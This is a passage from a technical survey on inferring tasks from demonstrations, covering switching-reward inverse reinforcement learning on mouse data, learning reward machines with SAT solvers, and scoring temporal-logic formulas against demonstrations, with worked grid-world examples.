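Hierarchical adversarial imitation adds options to GAIL. A high-level policy picks an option and a low-level policy acts on it, while the discriminator, which distinguishes expert from agent, takes the state, action and option as input. The demonstrations don't record which option was active, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the option at each step with its current policies and training those policies. This works in continuous environments without a model of the dynamics, but the options are neural networks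 and need not correspond to anything a person would call a subgoal. An option also fixes how to reach the goal. If someone builds a wall between A2 and A1, a policy that always goes left fails, whereas a planner given the subgoal can look for another way.

### Rewards that switch

In recent work, much of it on animals, the parts of a recording each have a full reward function instead of a single target state. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, assume that an animal is always in one of a few hidden modes, each with its own reward. Their model has two kinds of memory:

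- The probability of switching to another mode depends on the current mode and on where the animal is. A mouse that has just drunk is likely to want something else.
- Within a mode, the reward can depend on the previous state as well as the current one.

The program alternates between estimating the mode at each step and updating the rewards and switching probabilities. On simulated data where the true rewards were known, only the version with both kinds of memory recovered them accurately.

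Ke and colleagues then used recordings of ten thirsty mice that moved freely through a dark labyrinth of 127 nodes for seven hours. One end node gave water at most once every 90 seconds. The model found three modes without being given the locations of the water or the entrance, and the researchers named them water, home and explore. In the explore mode, the model assigned a mouse at the water port a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, which makes sense because the port stays dry for a while after each drink. The water segments consistently ended near a visit to the port, while simpler versions of the model produced water segments without any such visit.

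In a second dataset, where mice wandered around an empty arena, letting rewards depend on the previous state made predictions of new recordings worse. Ke and colleagues attribute this to the preprocessing, which merged repeated behaviours and so distorted time. The correlation between the learned rewards and measured dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, ranged from 0.04 to 0.48 across five modes, which modestly supports interpreting the modes as real motives.

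Remembering one previous state in the labyrinth already requires 127² = 16,129 combined states. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, avoid this growth with a small recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. The network gives each goal k a weight f_k, and the program combines it with how well the goal explains the action:

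P(goal k) = f_k · π_k(a | s) / Σ f_j · π_j(a | s).

If the network gives the key and the door equal weight at A3 and the operator goes left, the key has probability 0.88.

On the same labyrinth data, the method reached an average log-likelihood of −0.65 per step on held-out recordings, against −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model, so it gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 0.52 instead of 0.48. The comparison probably favours the newer method, because its network receives the current action before it assigns that step's goal, so its score does not purely measure prediction. Another test used a small grid where the correct answer was known, and the agent headed for a goal but gave up after hitting too many barriers. The new method recovered the value of giving up most accurately, with an error of 5.60 against 6.74 for a method with a single reward, but the single-reward method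 was slightly better for the original goal, with an error of 2.06 against 2.40.

Sheng and colleagues also applied the method to BridgeData V2, a large set of recordings of people steering a robot arm. They mapped each camera image to one of 2,048 states and each movement to one of 32 actions. With four goals, the method split the recordings into phases they call "approach or depart", "grasp", "carry" and "idle". The boundaries were similar across different objects and rooms. Nobody had labelled the true phases, so the evidence for these names is that the segments look right to a person.

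Motives may also change gradually in practice. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes mouse behaviour as a mixture of recurring patterns whose weights change over time, and derives a reward that changes with them. Deriving the reward is practical only when the states are discrete.

### How many cuts, and what a list leaves out

Fit to the data rarely determines the number of cuts. On the robot recordings, the log-likelihood of Sheng and colleagues' method rose from −1.81 with two goals to −0.82 with six and did not level off. They stopped at four because additional goals produced very short segments that captured small gripper adjustments. In the labyrinth, they chose three goals partly because the gains were already shrinking and partly because Ke and colleagues had used three. These choices are sensible, but another analyst could defend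 a different number and would then report different goals.

Where to cut a demonstration can be just as uncertain. The operator's only possible move at A1 fits the key and the door equally well, so the data don't determine which segment it belongs to. In Michini and How's tests too, the subgoal locations settled while the assignment of some moves was still changing. This matters little for a robot that needs only the locations, but more for someone who wants to know when an animal switched goals.

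Even a perfect list of subgoals cannot represent some tasks. "Go to A1, then to A5" has no branch for a door that is already open, and it fixes an order even when the order doesn't matter, as when a cook can chop the onions or the carrots first. A list also ends, so it cannot represent "keep returning to the kitchen". Michini and How's method handles a demonstration that runs in a circle, but it learns a set of places, not the instruction to go round again. A list also contains no prohibitions. Park and colleagues add them, but separately for each segment, so a rule that holds throughout the task has to be inferred in every segment. A finite-state machine can represent branches, loops and dead ends, and Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer one directly from an expert's behaviour.

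## Inferring reward machines from behaviour

A reward machine, the finite-state machine that tracks progress through a task and pays its rewards, has five parts:

- a finite set U of machine states, which we call nodes to keep them apart from the states of the environment,
- a starting node u₀,
- a set of labels, which the labelling function assigns to the states of the environment,
- a transition function δ_u(u, ℓ), which gives the next node when the machine is in node u and the environment enters a state with label ℓ, and
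- a reward function δ_r(u, ℓ), which gives the reward for that step.

Each cell of the robot's floor can be labelled with a single proposition: "key" for A1, "door" for A5, "wet" for A4 and "plain" for the other five cells. The machine for "key, then door, never wet" starts in the node "no key". Each entry in the table gives the next node and the reward.

| Node | plain | key | door | wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
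| No key | No key, 0 | Key held, 0 | No key, 0 | Dead end, 0 |
| Key held | Key held, 0 | Key held, 0 | Done, 1 | Dead end, 0 |
| Done | Done, 0 | Done, 0 | Done, 0 | Done, 0 |
| Dead end | Dead end, 0 | Dead end, 0 | Dead end, 0 | Dead end, 0 |

During the operator's eight moves, the machine stays in "no key" until the robot reaches A1, remains in "key held" on the way back and through the bottom row, and gives a reward of 1 at the door. A robot that touches the door too early loses only time. The LTL formula for this task was stricter because it treated an early visit to the door as a failure. Changing the entry for "no key" and "door" to "dead end" would make the machine match the formula.

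### Pairing the cell with the node

The current node supplies the memory that the robot's position lacks. Let the combined state be the pair (s, u). Its dynamics and reward are

P′(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ_u(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

r′(s, u, s′) = δ_r(u, L(s′)),

where L is the labelling function. The result is an ordinary MDP with at most 8 × 4 = 32 states. Cell A3 now appears once with the node "no key" and once with "key held", so its best move can differ between the two visits. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning and PPO work on the pairs without changes, as long as the agent can observe the labels and so keep track of the node.

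### Learning a machine from rewards

"Learning a reward machine" can refer to two problems. In the easier one, the learner observes the rewards, or at least whether each run succeeded, and must find a small machine that maps the recorded labels to the recorded rewards. For example, if the labels "plain, door" come with no reward and "plain, key, plain, door" with a final reward of 1, the learner can rule out a machine that gives a reward just for reaching the door.

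*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scheme, which Xu and colleagues (2020) and several others follow. The agent trains with its current reward machine until a run contradicts it, then learns a new machine that fits all the runs so far. If the robot's first machine gives a reward for reaching the door, the robot gets no reward the first time it arrives there without the key, and the learner has to revise the machine.

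Icarte et al. (2019), in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks where the agent cannot see everything that matters. They use a different criterion, searching for a machine that splits the problem into parts that the agent can solve without memory. On three such tasks, their method significantly outperformed the standard neural-network algorithms A3C, PPO and ACER.

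### When the sensors are wrong

Most of these methods assume perfect labels. Suppose the robot's sensor misses the key on a successful run. The record then shows the labels "plain, door" and a success, while other runs with the same labels ended without success. No machine fits both records. Other sensor errors do allow a consistent machine, but it has extra nodes that only account for the errors.

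Parac and colleagues designed their method, Prob-IRM, for this situation. It first uses Bayes' rule to turn each sensor reading into a probability. In their example, an office has 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not coffee is present. When the sensor fires, the probability of coffee is 0.65, because false alarms on the other 106 cells are about half as common as true detections.

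For each recorded run, the method then draws several label sequences from these probabilities. Each sequence becomes a training example with a penalty that grows with how often the sequence was drawn. An inductive logic program, the kind of tool that Baert and colleagues used to find traffic rules, looks for the machine that minimises its own length plus the penalties of the examples it fails to explain. An unlikely sequence has a low penalty, so the program can leave it unexplained instead of adding nodes for it.

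Once an agent is good at the task, it records mostly successes along one route, and rarer routes could disappear from the examples. Prob-IRM therefore adds sequences that it generates from the current reward machine.

While acting, the agent does not know for certain which node it is in, so it keeps a probability for each one. After the coffee sensor fires, the probabilities are 0.65 for "has coffee" and 0.35 for "no coffee yet". Its reward for a step is the increase in the probability of success minus the increase in the probability of failure. The program learns a new machine when these probabilities differ too much, on average, from how the runs ended.

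Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM with several levels of sensor noise, in discrete and continuous environments. It performed about as well as agents with a handcrafted reward machine and better than an agent that used a recurrent neural network for memory. Prob-IRM needs a supervisor who always reports correctly whether a run succeeded or failed, so it cannot learn from behaviour alone.

### What behaviour reveals about the machine

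In the harder problem, the learner sees an expert's behaviour but not the rewards or the machine's nodes. Topper and colleagues take a Bayesian approach to it. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) examines which machines can be identified from this behaviour and gives an algorithm that finds one of them. The learner knows the environment's dynamics and labels. The expert knows the machine and follows its maximum-entropy policy, π(a | s, u), which gives every action some probability.

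The learner cannot observe u, but the labels so far determine it. Let σ be the sequence of labels up to now and δ*(u₀, σ) the node that the machine reaches by processing σ from the start. The policy that an observer can see is then

π_tree(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δ*(u₀, σ)).

Shehab and colleagues' prefix tree policy lists the expert's action probabilities for every state and every history of labels that can lead there. They call it this because the possible label sequences branch like a tree.

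In the subgoal example, the operator at A3 moved left with probability 0.88 before fetching the key and 0.12 afterwards. The label histories are "plain" on the first visit and "plain, plain, key, plain, plain" on the second. An expert in one node has only one set of action probabilities for A3, so these histories must lead to different nodes. The general rule is:

if π_tree(a | s, σ) ≠ π_tree(a | s, σ′) for some state s and action a, then δ*(u₀, σ) ≠ δ*(u₀, σ′).

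Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a negative example. If the expert acts the same way after two histories, they do not necessarily lead to the same node, since an expert may act the same way in two different nodes.

### Machines that no behaviour can tell apart

Shehab and colleagues call two reward machines policy-equivalent if their experts have the same prefix tree policy in the given environment. No number of demonstrations in that environment can distinguish such machines.

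The robot's machine has a policy-equivalent version with three nodes. Once the machine reaches "done" or "dead end", the robot can't earn any more reward, so the expert wanders at random in both nodes. We can merge them into one node, "over", which the machine enters with a reward of 1 at the door and 0 at the wet cell. Every run earns the same reward as before, but the machine no longer has a separate node for failure.

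The rewards are also ambiguous, even when the nodes stay the same. Take γ = 0.9 and a second machine that gives a reward of 0.45 for picking up the key and −0.05 for each later step with the key in hand, except that stepping onto the door gives 0.5 and stepping into the wet cell gives −0.5. Every run has the same discounted total as under the original machine, including runs that end in the wet cell or never end. Someone reading the second machine might conclude that the operator values the key for its own sake, which would contradict the first machine.

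The environment also limits what behaviour can show. If the floor had no wet cell, the expert's behaviour could not reveal what the machine does when the robot gets wet.

Shehab and colleagues found this ambiguity in a test with three coloured blocks on three piles. The robot has to stack the blocks in arrangement a and then in arrangement b, without passing through a forbidden arrangement d. The true reward machine has four nodes and gives a reward of 1 on every step after success. Passing through d gives 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. The expert acts at random in both final nodes, so its behaviour afterwards looks the same whether it went through "a, then b" or "a, then d, then b". When the algorithm could use four nodes, it found more than 1,000 transition structures that fit the behaviour. With three nodes it found only one, up to renaming the nodes.

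### Finding a machine with a SAT solver

The algorithm turns the search into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of logical conditions. Programs called SAT solvers are very good at such problems. For a machine with n nodes, there is one variable b(i, k, j) for every pair of nodes i and j and every label k. It is true if label k takes the machine from node i to node j. The conditions are:

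- For each node i and label k, exactly one b(i, k, j) is true, so every label has one definite effect in every node.
- The two histories in each negative example end in different nodes.
- Optionally, repeating a label has no further effect: if label k leads to node j, it also keeps the machine in j.

The variables for one label k form a matrix Bₖ of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row i and column j if b(i, k, j) is true. The starting node is represented by a vector with a single 1. Multiplying this vector by the transposed matrix of each label in the history in turn gives a vector with a single 1 for the node that the history reaches. The second condition requires the two vectors of a negative example to have their 1s in different places.

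The algorithm begins with one node and adds another whenever the solver finds that no solution exists, so it returns a machine with as few nodes as possible. On the robot's floor, the operator at A3 mostly goes left at the start, mostly goes down after fetching the key, and moves at random after stepping into the wet cell and back. These three histories need different nodes, so one or two nodes are too few. Three nodes work, with 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 variables, and the solver returns a machine that merges "done" with "dead end".

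The SAT solution contains only the transitions. A second step finds rewards by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the pairs (s, u), where the reward may depend only on the node and the label.

### How much history is enough

The prefix tree policy has no last level, because histories can be arbitrarily long. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length

|S| · u_max²

are enough to find a policy-equivalent machine, where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is an upper limit on the number of nodes. For the robot's floor with at most four nodes, this is 8 × 16 = 128 steps.

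This holds because, when the true and learned machines run side by side, there are at most |S| · u_max² possible combinations of a cell, a node of the true machine and a node of the learned one. A longer history must visit some combination twice. Cutting out the loop between the two visits shortens the history without changing where it ends, so any contradiction between the learned machine and a long history also shows up in a short one.

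In practice, much less was enough. The table lists the tests by Shehab and colleagues, in which the algorithm received the exact policy for all histories up to the stated length.

| Task | States | Length needed by the theorem | Length used | Negative examples | Solver time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms in order | 16 | 256 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 |
| The same rooms with a hallway | 9 | 144 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 |
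| Stack blocks in three arrangements | 60 | 540 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 |

On all three tasks, the only transition structure the solver found was the true one, up to renaming the nodes. The hallway requires longer histories because the agent crosses it between rooms, so reaching the last node takes five labels instead of three. In the patrol task, the optional condition about repeated labels reduced the negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264 and made the whole procedure orders of magnitude faster, mostly because writing the examples into the solver took less time.

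The theorem assumes that the learner knows what the expert would do after every history, including histories that contain mistakes. After an early visit to the door, the operator goes to fetch the key if the visit was harmless and wanders if it was fatal, and only this behaviour distinguishes the two cases. With the probabilities from the subgoal example, the operator reaches the door before the key about once in 3,000 runs. A single recording of the eight moves fits both machines equally well.

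Finite recordings cause another problem, because two histories that lead to the same node will show slightly different action frequencies by chance, and a program that treated every difference as a negative example would add spurious nodes. The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), extends the results to demonstrations from an optimal policy. It adds tests on a robot arm with continuous states and on recordings of real mice.

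### Learning the labels as well

The method still needs someone to specify which cells count as "key" or "wet". *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement. The observer sees only the sequence of environment states, and the policy depends on that sequence instead of the labels.

The SAT problem gains one variable for each pair of a label p and a state s, which is true if s has label p. Each state must have exactly one label. The solver then chooses the labels and the transitions together, so that the two state sequences in every negative example end in different nodes. The same length, |S| · u_max², is still enough, although the labels and the transitions are now both unknown. The learned labels are numbers without meanings. On the robot's floor, the solver could at best give A1 its own label, and a person would have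 to recognise A1 as the place with the key.

One test used a 4-by-4 warehouse in which the robot sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. The expert shuttles between a pickup point and a drop-off point and avoids four dangerous cells. From histories of up to nine steps, the solver found 12 solutions, all the same machine under different names. Each had separate labels for the pickup point, the drop-off point and the dangerous cells, and one shared label for the other cells. In the patrol task, the solver recovered the four rooms and the order of the patrol. It returned 36 solutions because the names of the three nodes after the first can be ordered in six ways, and so can the names of three of the labels.

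### Asking about the most useful histories

The price of having no labels is a huge number of histories. The patrol task produced 382,000 of them up to length nine, which gave about 414 million negative examples. Most are redundant, because a longer history that stays in the same node adds no new information. Shehab and colleagues therefore let the program choose which histories to ask about:

1. Solve the SAT problem for all histories up to a short length and collect the machines that fit.
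2. Take a sample of these candidates and generate pairs of longer histories that end in the same cell.
3. For each pair, count how many candidates send both histories to the same node and how many send them to different nodes. Prefer the pairs that split the candidates most evenly.
4. Look up how the expert behaves after each history in the best pairs. If the behaviour differs, add the pair as a negative example, which eliminates every candidate that sends both histories to the same node.
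5. Allow histories one step longer and repeat until the remaining candidates differ only in names.

A pair that splits the candidates evenly can eliminate half of them at once, but only if the expert's behaviour differs across the pair. If the behaviour is the same, the pair eliminates none, since an expert can behave the same way in different nodes.

In the warehouse, more than 150,000 candidates remained after histories of up to three steps, and the program kept 10,000 of them. It then asked about 250 pairs per round, which it chose using samples of 100 candidates. All 15 trials reached the correct machine by history length 12. With samples of 50, the program needed length 18. Pairs chosen at random had eliminated almost no candidates by length 20.

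The patrol task started with 1,152 candidates at length six. By length 13, the method had reached the correct machine in 96.6% of 30 trials with samples of 200 candidates, and in 83.3% with samples of 100. Random pairs still left 378 candidates on average at that length. The next table compares the method with using all histories on this task.

| | All histories | Chosen histories |
|---|---|---|
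| Greatest length | 9 | 13 |
| Number of histories | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

Choosing histories saves much more memory than time. About two-thirds of the time with chosen histories went into solving the initial problem at length six, which this choice does not speed up.

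The queries are easy to answer only in a simulation. Each one requires the exact probabilities of the expert's actions in a given cell after a given route, and a human operator could provide these only by driving that route many times. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation and not yet a practical tool, and the method is limited to discrete states and actions.

### Other questions, and demonstrations on video

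An older approach uses queries about the task itself rather than the expert's behaviour. According to Shehab and colleagues, Memarian and colleagues (2020) build on L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning a finite-state machine by questioning an oracle that always answers correctly. In a membership query, the learner asks about one sequence, such as whether "plain, key, plain, door" completes the task. In a conjecture query, the learner proposes a whole machine and asks whether it is right. If it is not, the oracle must supply a sequence that the machine gets wrong. For example, if the proposed machine rewarded the robot just for reaching the door, the oracle would reply with "plain, door".

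A person who can recognise a finished job can easily answer membership queries. Conjecture queries are much harder, because the person must know that a machine is correct for every possible sequence before approving it. But the oracle's answers can resolve ambiguities in the behaviour, such as whether "a, then d, then b" counts as success in the block task.

Robots that learn from cameras have no list of grid cells to label. *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, from 2021, builds a machine from demonstrations and uses it to reward the robot for moves towards the goal and penalise moves away from it. Shehab and colleagues note that this method handles only single-stage tasks, where the machine's structure is simple. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, learn the machine directly from visual demonstrations of manipulation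 tasks. Their method needs neither predefined propositions nor known rewards, and it learns the machine's structure together with the events that move it from one node to the next. It therefore addresses the same gap as the 2026 SAT method, but it works from images instead of a small grid and does not guarantee finding an equivalent machine.

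## Scoring temporal-logic formulas against demonstrations

A temporal-logic formula can define the same kind of task as a reward machine, often in a single line. The formula for the robot was

(¬door U key) ∧ F door ∧ G ¬wet.

Tumova and colleagues define the operators exactly, starting from "until":

- φ₁ U φ₂ holds at step i if φ₂ holds at step i or some later step j, and φ₁ holds at every step from i up to the one before j.
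- F φ, "eventually φ", is short for "true U φ".
- G φ, "always φ", is short for ¬F ¬φ, meaning that φ never fails.

LTL traditionally describes infinite sequences, but demonstrations end. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) also describes the finite version, in which an "eventually" condition must come true before the recording stops and an "always" condition has to hold only during the recorded steps. The operator's run reaches the key at its third position and the door at its ninth, and never touches the wet cell, so all three parts of the formula hold.

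Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* that some finite-state machine can always check whether a run of bounded length satisfies a given specification. The machine for the robot's formula is the stricter version of the reward machine, where an early visit to the door leads to the dead end, except that stepping into the wet cell after the door also leads there. This is because "always" covers those steps too. A run satisfies the formula if it finishes in "done".

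### Better than chance

The formula "true" holds for every run, so it fits every set of demonstrations. Neider and Roy note that it is also the smallest formula that does. A useful score must therefore favour formulas that the expert satisfies and that random behaviour usually doesn't.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, derive such a score from the maximum-entropy model. They give every run that satisfies the formula a reward λ and every other run a reward of 0. Let q be the probability that uniformly random actions satisfy the formula, and p the probability that the expert does. Choosing λ so that the model succeeds with probability p gives

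P(τ) = P_random(τ) · p/q if τ satisfies the formula, and P_random(τ) · (1 − p)/(1 − q) otherwise.

The expert in this model resembles a random agent whose successes have become more frequent and whose failures have become rarer. For n demonstrations, of which k satisfy the formula, the log-likelihood relative to random behaviour is

k · ln(p/q) + (n − k) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The program cannot observe p, so it uses the observed share k/n. The sum then becomes

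score = n · [ p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ],

which is the number of demonstrations times the KL divergence between the expert's success rate and that of chance. For "true", p and q are both 1 and the score is 0.

Suppose a random robot starts on A3 and makes eight moves, where a move into a wall leaves it in place. Only one of its 4⁸ = 65,536 possible action sequences fetches the key, reaches the door and stays dry. The operator's single recording then gives these scores:

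| Formula | Chance rate q | Score |
|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | 0 |
| G ¬wet | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| (¬door U key) ∧ F door ∧ G ¬wet | 1/65,536 | 11.1 |

The full formula is about 28,000 times as probable as "never wet" alone, if both were equally probable beforehand.

A formula and its negation have the same score. "The robot gets wet at some point" has p = 0 and q = 0.57, so it also scores 0.86. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance and reject any formula with p below q.

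The score tolerates mistakes. Take ten demonstrations and two candidate formulas, A and B:

| Formula | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Random runs that satisfy it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 10% | 10 · (0.9 · ln 9 + 0.1 · ln(1/9)) ≈ 17.6 |
| B | 10 of 10 | 60% | 10 · ln(1/0.6) ≈ 5.1 |

The scores differ by 12.47, so A is e^12.47 ≈ 260,000 times as probable as B, even though one demonstration violates A. A and B would tie only if five of the ten demonstrations violated A.

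### The strictest formula wins

The score depends on a formula only through p and q. If the same demonstrations satisfy two formulas and one is stricter, the stricter one has an equal or lower q, so it scores at least as well. A formula that specified the operator's exact eight moves would score 11.1, the same as the real task, since no other eight-move run completes the task. If runs could be longer, specifying every move would score higher than the real task. Constraint inference has the same bias toward strictness, and the remedy in both cases is to limit the list of candidates.

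Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used the bias to speed up their search. Their agent moves on a grid and has to reach a yellow recharging tile without touching red lava. If it steps into blue water, it must dry off on a brown tile before it recharges. The agent already knew the requirements about lava and recharging, and had to learn the one about water from five demonstrations. The candidates were 930 formulas, each combining the known requirements with one new clause from a small grammar. One wrong candidate required the agent to be wet before it entered lava.

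The slow part is computing q, which took 0.4 seconds per formula on average and is hard in general. The program therefore first used a solver to work out which formulas imply which others. It then worked from the strictest formulas to the loosest and skipped a formula whenever a stricter neighbour fitted equally many demonstrations. It computed q for only 172 candidates and finished in about 95 seconds. The winning clause was

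H( (yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown) ),

where H means "at every step so far", P "at some step so far" and S "since". If the agent is on a recharging tile and has ever been in the water, it must not have been in the water since it last dried off. This is exactly the rule the demonstrators followed.

A yes-or-no formula cannot express every objective. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give the example "run as fast as possible". They note, however, that "win the race" produces the same behaviour if the runner risks losing at every step. Reward machines can assign graded rewards, and Topper and colleagues report that their method for inferring them compares favourably with one that learns only yes-or-no rewards.

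### Intentions and luck

When the dynamics are random, an expert can try to satisfy a formula and fail. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) gives a small example. An agent can "try" or "not try", and trying leads to a good state 1% of the time. Its goal is G good, "always be in the good state". In three recordings of ten steps each, the demonstrator always tries and reaches the good state once.

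Kasenberg and Scheutz measure how badly a run breaks a formula by its violation cost, the smallest number of steps one would have to delete for the rest to satisfy the formula. A robot that crosses a puddle once therefore breaks "never wet" less badly than one that stands in it. Later steps count for less. A good formula is short and has a much lower violation cost on the demonstrations than on runs of a random policy. They search for such formulas with genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best candidates.

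They compared a cost that uses only the states the demonstrator visited with one that uses the actions. The second is the expected cost of a policy that chooses among the actions the demonstrator took in each situation. With states only, 18 of 20 searches returned "always false", a formula that no run can satisfy, and two returned G good. With actions, all 20 searches found G good.

In the second test, a vacuum-cleaning robot had to vacuum until the room was clean, but also had to recharge. All 20 searches found "the room is always clean" and "the room will always eventually be clean", and none found the formula that generated the behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formulas describe the behaviour at least as well, because they lead to the same runs. Searches with the action-based cost took about nine hours on average, although the environment has only 77 states. Kasenberg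 and Scheutz also acknowledge that an ordinary reward could express both tasks. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) cites another paper that combines temporal logic with inverse reinforcement learning, *LTL-Based Non-Markovian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Afzal and colleagues.

The KL score has the same weakness as the state-based cost, since it depends only on whether each run succeeded. A failed run multiplies the likelihood by (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is below 1 whenever the expert does better than chance, so a failure can only count against the true formula. As with soft constraints, the maximum-entropy model treats chance outcomes as if the expert chose them, so it does not predict that the expert will guard against slipping.

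Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia therefore replace maximum entropy with maximum causal entropy. The equations are the same as for soft constraints, but over whole histories instead of states. A history that ends in success has value θ and one that ends in failure has value 0. The program adjusts θ until the resulting policy succeeds as often as the expert. Each demonstrated action then provides evidence, whether or not the run succeeded.

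They tested both models on a single failed run, in which wind pushed the agent off course on its way to a recharging tile. The older model ranked the actual task below "avoid lava", "recharge" and even the trivial formula "true". The causal model made the actual task more than three times as likely as any of these.

The calculation takes a lot of computation because there are so many possible histories. With four actions, two possible outcomes per move and ten moves, there are 8¹⁰, or about a billion. Most differences between histories have no effect on what counts as success afterwards. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia store the task as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that merges histories with the same possible futures and skips choices that make no difference. The diagram's size grows only in proportion to the length of the run. On their 8-by-8 grid, the diagrams for the formulas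 other than "true" had between 523 and 1,913 nodes, and the program built each in two seconds or less.

The demonstrations on this grid were six runs of the recharging task, with a limit of ten steps and a 1 in 32 chance of slipping on each move. One run failed because the agent kept slipping and couldn't dry off in time. The table gives the log-likelihood of each candidate relative to "true".

| Candidate | Relative log-likelihood |
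|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Do not recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava, do not recharge while wet | −2 |
| Avoid lava, recharge | 4 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge, do not recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The true task beats the runner-up by a factor of e¹², about 160,000. A clause's effect on the score depends on the other clauses in the formula. Adding "avoid lava" to "recharge" lowers the score by 1, but adding it to "recharge, do not recharge while wet" raises the score by 12. A search that evaluated clauses one at a time would discard two of the three correct ones.

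### Proposing new formulas

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia chose these candidates by hand. There are infinitely many possible formulas, and no gradient for a program to follow from one to a better one. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS; Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to find candidates. It looks for places where the expert's behaviour is surprising under the current candidate, and uses them to guess which runs the candidate misclassifies.

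Suppose the current candidate is "avoid lava and recharge", and the agent slips into the water, walks out of its way to a drying tile and then heads for a recharging tile. The detour is surprising under this candidate because a direct route to the recharging tile would also have succeeded. DISS therefore tentatively labels the direct route a failure and searches for a small automaton that rejects it. One such automaton requires the agent to dry off before recharging.

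In general, DISS repeats four steps:

1. Pick a small automaton that agrees with all the runs labelled so far as successes or failures. At the start there are none.
2. Compute the maximum-causal-entropy policy for this automaton and the surprise of the demonstrations, −ln P(demonstrations).
3. Calculate how the surprise would change if the alternatives at each point of the demonstrations were worth more or less. Choose a point where the effect is large, and sample a run that leaves the demonstrations there.
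4. Reverse the label that the automaton gives this run and add it to the list.

Actions the expert passed up should usually be worth less than the one chosen. When the expert takes a risky action, the outcomes that didn't occur should usually be worth more than the one that did, because the expert accepted the risk. DISS scores each automaton by its size plus how surprising the demonstrations are under it. It sometimes accepts a worse automaton to avoid getting stuck, and every ten rounds it returns to one of the best earlier ones.

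DISS was tested on an 8-by-8 grid with one or two unlabelled demonstrations. In one test, it already knew that the agent had to recharge and avoid lava. Given a single unfinished demonstration, it found a probable automaton that included the drying rule in fewer than six rounds. In the other test, it started with no knowledge of the task and learned both the drying rule and that lava is a dead end from two complete demonstrations. DISS found more probable automata than two baselines, one that lists automata from the smallest upwards and one that changes labels at random points. The difference in running time was small in the second test, where DISS took 542 seconds, the listing baseline 617 and the random baseline 764. Most of this time went into computing a policy for each new automaton, so the method returns a policy along with the task.

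The automata that DISS learned still differed from the true one in some transitions, because those differences had practically no effect on behaviour on this grid within 15 steps. Distinguishing such automata requires evidence from another environment or a preference built into the prior, as it does for policy-equivalent reward machines.

### Templates for common tasks

Both of these causal methods need the dynamics. Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, avoid this by limiting the formulas to three templates that cover many everyday tasks:

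- **Prohibitions and other permanent rules.** G τ, for example "never touch the wet cell".
- **Required events.** π → F ω, meaning that if condition π holds, event ω must happen.
- **Orderings.** π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁), meaning that if event ω₁ applies, event ω₂ must not happen before it.

The user supplies the propositions, the labelling function and the lists of possible rules and events. Learning a formula then means choosing which rules, events and orderings to include. The method estimates a probability for each combination by random sampling, and these probabilities also show how uncertain the choice is.

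The prior includes each rule and each event with probability 0.8. For the orderings, Shah, Kamath and colleagues tried three priors. One puts all events in a single chain. Another allows several independent chains and, after each event, starts a new chain with probability 0.3. The third arranges the events in trees, where each event must come before everything that branches off it.

The likelihood uses a rough substitute for the chance rate q. A formula with N clauses has 2^N combinations of true and false clauses, and only one of them satisfies the formula. If all are equally likely, q is 1/2^N, so each additional clause doubles the likelihood a formula gains from every demonstration that satisfies it. This favours strict formulas over "true" without any model of the environment. A demonstration that breaks the formula cancels the evidence from four that satisfy it.

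The substitute q can be far from the real chance rate. "Never wet", "eventually key", "eventually door" and "no door until key" are four clauses, so q = 1/16, while the real rate for eight random moves is 1/65,536. "Eventually key" also follows from "no door until key", so including it adds no information but still doubles the likelihood of every demonstration.

Shah, Kamath and colleagues also tried a likelihood that gives every satisfied formula the same value, regardless of its number of clauses. As expected, it put most of the probability on simple, uninformative formulas that every demonstration satisfied.

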